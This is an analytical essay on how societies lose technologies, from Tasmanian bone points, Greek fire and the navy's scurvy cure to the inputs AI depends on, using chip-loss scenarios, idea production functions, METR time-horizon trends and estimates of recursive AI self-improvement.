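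The archaeological record is a stronger objection to the model. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make. A person broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, these harder crafts should have been lost first. Henrich considers the canoes crude, and notes that women often swam alongside to pull them, but he has no similar answer for the baskets.

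Read and Andersson argue that even small societies have plenty of capable people. Among 500 people, ten will be in the top 2% for any given ability. Halving a population from 8,000 to 4,000 matters only for a talent found in about one person in 8,000, which they compare to an IQ of 155, and sharpening a bone doesn't require such rare talent. Henrich uses his archers to answer this kind of criticism, since his model depends on how far pupils usually fall short of their teacher. But an α/β ratio of 6 is much more plausible for archery than for bone points. Henrich hoped that experiments would measure α and β for real crafts. Without such measurements, one can choose a ratio to fit almost any loss.

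Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution and found that shrinking populations still lost skill, though they had to shrink further to lose the same amount. Critics have also tested the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner, and changing it made a bigger difference. Anthropologists who study small societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated people who copied only a parent, or whatever was most common, population size no longer affected skill. With random copying, it mattered only within a certain range.

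Henrich defends his assumption that every learner can find the best teacher as a cautious one, since a skill that decays even then should decay faster when they can't. This is a good reason to expect decay, but it doesn't show that the population's size causes it. If everyone learns from a parent, a skill can decay as fast among 4,000 people as among 800, and the flooding of the land bridge wouldn't explain the decay. Henrich has a better reply for mixed cases, where some people learn from their parents and the rest from the best practitioner. He shows that skill then changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

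People can also respond to a loss of skill by practising for longer or accepting worse results. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose nets used to bring in 100 fish a day and now bring in 90. The group might switch to a simpler method, as Henrich's account requires, but if it has fewer people to feed, it might keep using the nets.

### Islands, farms and a harpoon

If population size matters as much as the model implies, larger societies should generally have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this prediction alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported the prediction.

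In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island groups in Oceania. Islands with more people tended to have more kinds of tools and more complex ones. In the figures that Read and Andersson reproduce, Malekula had 1,100 people and an average of 3.2 parts per tool, while Manus had 13,000 people and an average of 6.6. The pattern has exceptions, such as Tikopia, where 1,500 people made more complex gear than the 9,200 people of Chuuk.

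Read objects to the inclusion of Hawaii, which had a barter economy and large fish farms. Without it, the correlation between population and tool complexity is 0.61, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The correlation between tool complexity and exposure to ocean currents, which makes fishing riskier, is 0.71. With only nine islands, the difference is too small to show which explanation is better. Kline and Boyd had also recorded whether each island had much contact with others, and Read found no sign that islands with more contact had more complex tools than expected for their populations. This counts against Henrich's version of the theory, although a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of nine or ten islands.

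The other supporting study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 farming and herding peoples. Those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique, which offers another explanation for this result. Larger societies have more specialists, who can spend their time mastering one difficult trade. A village with a full-time blacksmith may have better metalwork than one where everyone does a little, even though fewer people practise the craft.

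Population size has been a poor predictor of tool complexity among hunter-gatherers. The Angmaksalik Inuit of eastern Greenland numbered about 420 in their earliest census and made a harpoon with 33 parts, the most complex implement on record from any hunter-gatherer people. Counting parts is a rough measure of how hard a tool is to learn to make, but it is hard to believe that this harpoon was easier than a bone point. The measure also matters in theoretical work. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead modelled complexity as the degree to which a technique's parts depend on one another, population size mattered much less.

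### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the number of people directly, though only on a small scale. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of different sizes, the largest with 16 members. Participants could see how everyone had scored and then look at one person's design. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in larger groups performed better. Read and Andersson dispute this, saying that the larger groups did worse and that the small groups were merely more likely to lose a design by chance. Derex and colleagues replied that they would expect group size to matter mainly through such chance effects.

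Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues set up chains of learners for image editing and knot tying. Each new participant could learn from one member of the previous generation in some chains and from five in others. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the chains with five teachers did markedly better. Here too, participants in the image-editing task knew the scores, and they tended to copy the most successful person.

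Fay and colleagues got a very different result with paper planes. They recruited 543 students, most of whom took one place in a chain of eight generations. Students after the first generation were shown one, two or four planes from the previous generation and how far each had flown. They had 90 seconds to study each plane, then five minutes to build their own. In a separate condition, 31 students worked alone and built eight planes each.

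| Planes available to study | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own previous plane | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had started with an advantage, because their best first-generation planes flew farther and their designs varied more. Students in every condition tended to copy good planes more closely than bad ones, but those who saw more planes copied less faithfully overall. Fay and colleagues suggest that studying four designs in a row overloaded the students' memory.

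The experiments' differing results can be reconciled by looking at how learners chose whom to study. Extra teachers helped when learners could see who was good and ignore the rest, but not when they had to study everyone. As Read and Andersson point out, all of these groups were far smaller than a hunter-gatherer society. The results show how many teachers a person can usefully learn from, not how many practitioners a craft needs to survive.

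### Contact and ease of copying

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people make virtual artefacts alongside computer programs that could also learn, and varied the population's size and how connected it was. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any individual could in the same time. They did best when it was easy to learn from others and when the population was large but only partly connected. Partial connection may help because separate groups try different things and can combine them later. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a mathematical model with a similar result, in which occasional migration between populations with different techniques produces inventions that neither population had.

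This evidence supports the mechanism in Henrich's model better than it supports his account of Tasmania. People do learn selectively from skilled people, and copying errors can erode a skill. Contact gives learners access to better teachers and new ideas, and a technique that is easy to copy can survive with few practitioners. Headcount is a weak predictor because it measures neither contact nor ease of copying. If fewer students take up computer science, for example, the field could still keep its skills, as long as those who remain can find the best practitioners and learn most of what they know.

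## How often technologies vanish, and what it would take to lose AI

An isolated island can lose a craft that people on the mainland still practise. It is much harder for the whole world to lose one, and how often that happens depends on what we count as a loss. People may forget the exact recipe for something but remember the idea, as the United States did with Fogbank. They may become unable to make anything that does the same job. They may lose the industry that made it cheap, so that a specialist could still produce one but hardly anyone could afford it. Or they may forget the idea itself, so that nobody thinks of trying.

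### The case that technologies don't die

KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never* (2011) recounts Kevin Kelly's claim on American public radio that he couldn't find any invention that "has disappeared completely from Earth". The journalist Robert Krulwich expected to find a counterexample within half an hour. He tried six pages of farm tools from an 1895 catalogue, but people were still making every one. Krulwich then put three of listeners' suggestions to Kelly: a spiked bridge that Roman sailors dropped onto enemy ships, the magnetic memory cores in early computers, and radium suppositories. Kelly replied that people still make gangplanks, magnetic cores for other uses, and radioactive devices for treating the rectum.

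Krulwich conceded, but Kelly admitted in The Technium that the dispute might be "a game of semantics". A gangplank is not a Roman boarding bridge, so Kelly's examples show only that the ideas survive and that people could probably make an equivalent, which is less than he claimed. CogDogBlog's *Not One Tech Extinction* (2011) quotes an earlier version, in which Kelly wrote that supposedly extinct technologies "still survive in some fashion", a standard so loose that it is hard to imagine what would count as extinct.

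In *We rarely lose technology*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois makes the more careful claim that the technologies we truly lose are mostly ones we don't care about. He thinks this is because people usually document an important technology, or can work out how to make it from surviving examples. He finds that some famous lost technologies never existed, such as the flexible glass that a Roman inventor supposedly showed to the emperor Tiberius. Others, such as Stradivarius violins, are probably the work of very skilled people with no secret technique. He accepts a few real losses, including a method for turning human body parts into something like stone. Its inventor, the nineteenth-century Italian Girolamo Segato, destroyed his notes shortly before he died.

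That explanation is hard to test, because it is easy to conclude that nobody cared about a technology once it has been lost. A better test is to look for something people badly wanted and lost anyway.

### Greek fire and the Antikythera mechanism

From about 673, Byzantine sailors sprayed enemy ships with a burning liquid that stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, describes how closely the emperors guarded it. One of them wrote that an angel had revealed the secret and that no other nation should ever learn it. In 814 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the spraying tubes and some of the liquid, but they couldn't make the weapon work.

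Nobody knows the exact recipe for Greek fire. But Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that the main ingredient was petroleum, and he had already led an attempt to recreate the weapon with light crude oil. Modern armies have a similar weapon, napalm, so the world has lost only the recipe.

The Byzantines lost more than that, and secrecy may not have been the main reason. Charles suggests that they either forgot how to propel the flame or lost control of the territory that supplied the oil. If they lost the oil, even a complete written recipe wouldn't have let them keep making the weapon.

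The Antikythera mechanism was a more serious loss. Sponge divers found this Greek astronomical calculator in a shipwreck in 1901. A hand crank turned bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. It dates from around the second century BC, and nothing of similar complexity appeared until the astronomical clocks of the fourteenth century.

Only about a third of the Antikythera mechanism survives, in 82 fragments. In *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021) used X-ray scans of the fragments to work out how the front might have displayed the planets. The gearing for Venus is an example of what the makers had to know. Babylonian astronomers had an accurate rule that Venus goes through 720 cycles in 1,151 years. Because 1,151 is prime, a machine based on that rule would need a gear with 1,151 teeth.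 An inscription on the mechanism contains the number 462, which points to a different rule of 289 cycles in 462 years. The two ratios agree to about five decimal places, and both new numbers have small factors (289 is 17 × 17, and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11), so a maker could use gears with fewer than 100 teeth.

The lost craft therefore included a way of choosing numbers as well as skill in cutting bronze. Freeth and colleagues could recover some of it because two numbers happened to survive, 462 for Venus and 442 for Saturn. Their model fits the surviving evidence, but parts of it are educated guesses, such as a pointer for eclipses that has left no physical trace.

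People could still read about Greek astronomical calculating machines after the knowledge of how to build them was lost. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* quotes Cicero's description of a similar device by Archimedes. That description was itself nearly lost. Most of Cicero's book was missing until 1819, when a librarian found it underneath another text on reused parchment, though shorter mentions of the device survived elsewhere.

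### Roman concrete

The written recipe for Roman concrete survived even though the practice of making it was lost. The architect Vitruvius recorded the recipe in the first century BC, but Roman builders didn't always follow it. Nature Asia (2025) reports that researchers who studied an unfinished building site at Pompeii inferred that workers there used "hot mixing". In this method, builders add water to quicklime and the other ingredients together, which heats the mixture and leaves lumps of lime that can later dissolve and seal cracks. Archaeology Magazine's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed* notes that this seems to contradict Vitruvius.

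Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing in concrete from a latrine at the emperor Hadrian's villa. They attribute much of its strength to a slow reaction with carbon dioxide, which filled the pores with calcite over many centuries. The builders also used about two parts of volcanic material to one of lime, rather than the three Vitruvius recommended. The two studies looked at different buildings, so both could be right. But if the durability came largely from centuries of exposure to air, the Romans could not have known about it or recorded it.

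*Experimental Characterization of Steel and Concrete as Construction Materials* attributes the loss of Roman concrete to the end of large building projects after the western empire collapsed, which also ended the apprenticeships that passed on the skill. The supply of materials also mattered. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* reports that builders without volcanic ash used crushed brick, which made a weaker mortar, and that the Roman technique lasted into the Middle Ages. So the industry probably disappeared before the finer points of the craft were lost.

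People have long since built a bigger concrete industry than Rome's. Modern Portland cement hardens faster and bears heavier loads, though Roman structures last much longer, as *Naturally Derived Cements Learned from the Wisdom of Ancestors* points out. Modern structures wear out sooner partly because the steel bars inside their concrete rust. The comparison is also biased in favor of Roman concrete, because the worst of it crumbled long ago.

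### The cure for scurvy

The British navy lost a cure for scurvy that it badly wanted. *Scurvy* recounts how the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with the disease into six pairs in 1747 and gave each pair a different remedy. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. *Technically Lost*, an essay on how inventions disappear, dates the navy's general adoption of citrus to 1799. In 1860 the navy replaced lemon juice with lime juice, which contained far less of what we now call vitamin C.

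Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages. Scurvy takes months to develop, and most crews now reached a port with fresh food before they fell ill. The disease stayed rare, and people credited the lime juice. The main exceptions were polar expeditions, which went without fresh food for a long time. A British Arctic expedition of 1875 took lime juice and still had a severe outbreak.

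Doctors also had too many explanations to choose from. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice, described a polar crew that had stayed free of scurvy for two and three-quarter years. It credited measures including dry decks, careful selection of the crew and cheerfulness, and recommended a band as a very useful way to keep the crew cheerful. In May 1900, *The Lime-Juice Ration* still called it an "article of medical faith" that remedies such as a daily dose of lime juice had practically eradicated scurvy. Researchers only began to recover the real explanation a few years later, through experiments on guinea pigs.

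This case counts against the view that people lose only what they don't care about. The navy had money, written records and a strong interest in healthy sailors, and it could have bought lemons at any time. It lost the cure for scurvy because it didn't know which property of the juice mattered, and because shorter voyages had removed the test that would have exposed the mistake. Safety measures are especially prone to this kind of loss, since a useless one looks the same as a good one until something goes wrong.

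### Objections to the optimists

Lists of lost technologies leave out the ones that nobody remembers. *Technically Lost* gives the example of a printing industry that flourished in the medieval Middle East from the ninth to the fourteenth century and was then forgotten until historians recently rediscovered it. The essay finds just one technology that is still both missing and unequalled, an early electronic composing machine called the Electronium. That count is a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there are.

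The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, suggested in reply to Kelly that finished technologies usually survive but people forget the steps that led to them. For example, hobbyists still make superb stone arrowheads, but nobody practises the clumsy methods that came before.

Readers who discussed *We rarely lose technology* on the forum Hacker News in 2025 objected that the past 200 years are an exception. The historian Beatrice Heuser, quoted in *Technically Lost*, similarly writes that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot inventions and rediscovered them centuries later. If printing, trade and large populations have since made knowledge safer, those earlier losses are a poor guide to the future. But 200 years is a short period to judge from, and it didn't include a worldwide collapse.

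Modern economies can also lose products in a new way, when a small manufacturer depends on a supplier that mainly serves a larger market. One reader imagined a firm that makes magnetic sensors for a few university laboratories, using a special material from a supplier whose main customers make hard drives. When the hard-drive market disappears, the supplier closes its production line, and the sensor firm is far too small to pay for reopening it. Another reader replied that there are many other kinds of magnetic sensor. That is true, so the world would lose a particular product but keep an equivalent.

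Something similar happened with the F-1 engine, which powered the rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. *Technically Lost* describes how NASA engineers had to re-engineer almost all of it in 2013, although the agency had kept every design document. Workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks they never wrote down, and many standard parts from the 1960s were no longer on sale.

### What AI depends on

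These histories suggest that a technology is least likely to be lost when many people use it, demand for it continues, its makers are open about how it works, and many independent people hold copies of the knowledge behind it. The history of scurvy suggests that users must also be able to tell when the technology has stopped working. AI has an enormous number of users and strong demand, but the leading laboratories keep much of their knowledge secret. Some of AI's ingredients would also be much easier to replace than others.

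| Ingredient | How easily people can copy or replace it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Perfectly, within hours | The owner deletes every copy |
| Code | Perfectly | It omits choices that engineers never wrote down |
| Training data | Perfectly, but the files are huge | Original web pages vanish, or owners withdraw permission |
| Chips | Slowly, in very few factories | A war or disaster stops production |
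| Electricity | In most countries, but new plants take years | A lasting grid failure |
| Staff | Over years of working together | Teams break up |

The weights are the easiest part to save. In 2024 Meta published the 405 billion weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. At two bytes each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive, taking up 810 gigabytes. But they can't be used without a computer. The model needs about 810 billion calculations to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a typical word, and a person doing one calculation a second by hand would need about 26,000 years to finish them.

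Files also disappear through carelessness. NASA probably taped over its best recordings of the first Moon landing because it was short of tape, and the social network MySpace lost more than 50 million files in a server failure in 2019. Extra copies help only if they don't share a weakness. If each of five copies has a 10% chance of disappearing before anyone replaces it, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if one company controls all five, someone there could delete them all in an afternoon.

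A model with published weights is much safer from loss than one with secret weights, because thousands of people may have downloaded it. A secret model depends on its owner to preserve it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This preserves the exact models, which matters to researchers who want to study them later, but Anthropic did not promise to keep them all available to users.

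For most other purposes an equivalent model would do, and equivalents keep getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that once cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. If a laboratory lost a four-year-old model, others could match its general ability for a small fraction of the original price, though the new model would differ in many details of its behavior.

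Chips are a much weaker point. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, although it has begun production in Arizona. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Both companies are in a position similar to the sensor firm's, except that a large part of the world economy depends on them.

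### If one laboratory closed

If a leading AI company went bankrupt, its customers would lose access to its models, at least for a while. If that company were Anthropic, its promise to preserve model weights would lapse when outsiders most needed it. But the weights would be valuable, so creditors would probably sell them, and other companies would buy the chips and hire the staff. Rivals already have models that are roughly as capable, so the world would most likely recover any lost capability within months. Staff who had moved to competitors would still know some of the company's unpublished methods.

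Safety knowledge might be less likely to survive a sale than the model's capabilities. A buyer could get the weights, which preserve the capabilities in full, without the monitoring systems around them or without the employees who knew how that model tended to misbehave.

### If advanced chip production stopped for years

A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of new AI chips, but existing chips would keep working. Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how long they would last. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about 59% of them to the chips or their memory, or roughly one fault a year for every ten chips. Many of these faults didn't destroy the chip, so fewer than 10% of chips would probably be lost each year at first, though chips may fail more often as they age.

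In the table's scenario, the world loses 10% of its AI chips each year and the efficiency trend reported by Epoch AI continues. The last column combines both effects to show how much the remaining chips could do compared with what all AI chips can do today.

| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Compute needed for a given ability | What the remaining chips could do (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
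| 1 | 90% | 35% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 73% | 4.4% | 16 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.55% | 107 |

On these assumptions, AI would keep advancing without any new chips. But the figures in the last column are almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months the figure for the fifth year falls from 107 to about 12. Researchers also found these efficiencies while their supply of compute was growing fast, which let them run ever larger experiments. With a shrinking supply, they would probably find fewer. Progress would slow sharply, but it would not necessarily stop.

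A reversal would take much longer. After ten years at the same rate of loss, about 35% of the chips would still work. Meta's 16,384 chips would be down to about 5,700, enough for some 700 eight-chip servers, each able to run a compressed version of the largest Llama 3.1 model. People could still run AI models, but without the industry that made them cheap, hospitals, armies and companies would bid for the remaining machines, and most of today's users might have to do without.

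New factories would take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024, even with its suppliers intact and experienced engineers from Taiwan. If a war killed or scattered those engineers, others would have to relearn much of what they knew, and the delay could easily last a decade. Meanwhile, factories elsewhere could make older kinds of chips, which can also run AI models but use more electricity for the same work.

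Such a pause might help safety researchers by giving them longer to study each model before a stronger one arrived. But they would have to compete for scarce chips with everyone else who wanted to use AI.

### If a catastrophe struck the whole world

A nuclear war or an extremely deadly pandemic could take away electricity, chip factories and most specialists at once. Copies of AI models' weights would survive in many places, but not forever. Flash drives can lose their data after some years without power. Magnetic tape can last for decades in a cool, dry room, but only someone with a working tape drive can read it. The idea of AI would be the least likely to be lost, because libraries around the world have textbooks that explain how to train a neural network.

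The industry would be the slowest part to return. The first transistor was built in 1947, about 75 years before the chips that trained the models of the early 2020s. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing that such chips could be made, but a small population could spare few people to specialise. *Technically Lost* also raises the possibility that too little easily accessible fossil fuel would be left to power a second industrial revolution. Recovery might take several decades if many industrial regions survived, and centuries if few did.

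Opinions about whether recovery would happen at all are mostly guesses, because no society has ever rebuilt from a collapse of modern industry. A commenter on Watson's *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* believes most scholars of existential risk put the chance of recovery above 90%, as long as something like the scientific method survives.

Some people might get AI back much sooner if they had a stored model, a few working servers and a generator. They could ask it how to purify water or repair a power station. But they would probably not have the people who tested the model or the systems that monitored it, and they would find it hard to check its advice.

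## Why AI progress needs growing inputs, and where they stand

If chip factories closed, AI could keep improving for a while, because researchers would find ways to get more out of the remaining chips. How long that could last depends on whether a constant research effort produces steady progress. In most industries economists have studied, steady progress has needed more and more research. AI's rapid progress since 2019 has come with inputs that grew several-fold a year.

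### Why steady progress needs growing effort

An idea production function is an equation relating the rate of new discoveries to research effort and to what people already know. The economist Charles Jones published the most common version in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of technology, E is research effort, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in Henrich's model, measures how much harder further gains become as technology advances. If β is 0, the same effort raises technology by the same percentage whatever the level of A, but if β is positive, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

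Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The next table shows the simplest case, in which λ and β are both 1 and a unit of effort always adds the same amount to technology. Technology starts at 1, and the first year's effort adds 1.

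| Year | Technology, constant effort | Growth that year | Technology, effort doubling yearly | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 1,024 | 100% |

With constant effort, technology advances every year, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 10%. If effort stopped completely, the level of technology, A, would stay where it was, because the equation has no term for forgetting and so cannot describe a reversal.

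### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but sustaining it took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures that research by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. The economists found similar patterns in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

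We can use their figures to estimate how transistor density would have grown without the extra researchers. If λ is 1, then β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have kept rising, but by 2014 it would have been doubling about every eight years instead of every two.

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Alexey Guzey and colleagues, 2021) argues that economy-wide productivity statistics are a poor measure of innovation. That objection doesn't apply to the figures for transistors, which people can count. But chip companies also research things like power use and chip design, so their total research spending is only a rough guide to the effort that went into increasing transistor density.

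Another criticism draws on Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), which argued that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more, while a doubling today adds billions. On this view, ideas may be no harder to find than they used to be. This is a reasonable objection to the title of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, but it doesn't support the pace claim, because if constant effort adds constant amounts, percentage growth still falls, as the table shows.

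### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply the equation to AI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the horizon for a 50% success rate on software tasks doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

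The argument has three premises. A model's horizon depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with E standing for the compute that laboratories spend on experiments. And compute for experiments grows as fast as compute for training. Together these imply that

growth rate of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

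Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Whatever its exact value, this ratio is constant, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Better algorithms can't make up the difference, because finding them takes experiments, which also need compute.

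A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months at 7 months per doubling, or 103 months at half that growth rate.

A more realistic forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Compared with simply extending the trend, this forecast delays a 50% success rate on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% success rate by 7 years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

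The researchers tested one part of the argument on data from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but hardly at all in algorithms. If s is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

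This is a good fit, but it comes from only two model families, and the largest models fell slightly below the line. A curve that bends downwards fitted better, and with it the slowdown is forecast to delay one-week tasks by 7 years instead of 2.

The forecast assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research, and an error in this assumption is the most likely to overturn it. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the equation, the result hardly changed: halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumed that staff grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI could do researchers' work, research labour could grow much faster, and Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would then stop applying.

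### The trend since the forecast

The horizon has recently grown faster than it did from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added more long tasks to the test, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Trend | Doubling time | From one hour to one working month | At half that growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 52 months | 103 months |
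| Since 2023 | 131 days | 32 months | 64 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 22 months | 43 months |

Some of this acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in this range can greatly lengthen a model's measured horizon. The best models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes the trend since 2023 look too steep. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. In METR's figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

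The growth rate is also more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would shift a forecast by about 8 months at the old pace and by less than 4 months at the pace since 2024.

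A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can reliably do all work of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Most of the tasks are self-contained software tasks that can be graded automatically. The human times METR used came from people who were new to the material, and an employee who knows a project well would often be quicker. By May 2026, METR was also warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

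In November, METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Abilities that a computer can check were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that required judgement.

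If the horizon is growing about twice as fast as before, compute should be too, according to the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived. There is little sign of this, although laboratories have published almost nothing about their training compute since 2024. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, probably explains part of the faster growth. Laboratories could at first increase its use very quickly because it took up so little of their compute, but they can't repeat that gain once it takes up a large share. The other likely explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, an effect that would last longer.

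### When AI does the research

AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this loop would make acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even if human staff and compute stopped growing. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1.

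The first number is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to the growth in research effort that produces it. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is how strongly better algorithms raise AI capability, which the researchers put at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The third is how much research effort increases with each additional point on that scale. It has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%.

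The best available estimate is that each point on the index makes engineers 9% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely overestimating, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

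At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. If the laboratories hired more people and improved their algorithms by an extra 1%, the better models would then add another 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI would be amplifying the progress that people and compute had started, and the acceleration would fade if the workforce and compute stopped growing. If the product were above 1, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last.

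Even a strong loop could run into a bottleneck. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred, the total would fall by almost half, but further improvements to that process would save almost nothing. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process. Some algorithms also help only very large models, so laboratories would need more compute to benefit from them.

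AI's contribution to research is still uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite laboratories' own tests, in which models generally did better on an optimisation problem than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. They expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. If AI instantly did half of all research work, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go only twice as fast.

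Compute may be less of a bottleneck if AI wastes less of it. *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. In the idea production function, using compute twice as efficiently has the same effect as having twice as much. Better decisions could therefore offset part of a slowdown in chip supply, but the 64% win rate doesn't measure how much compute they would save.

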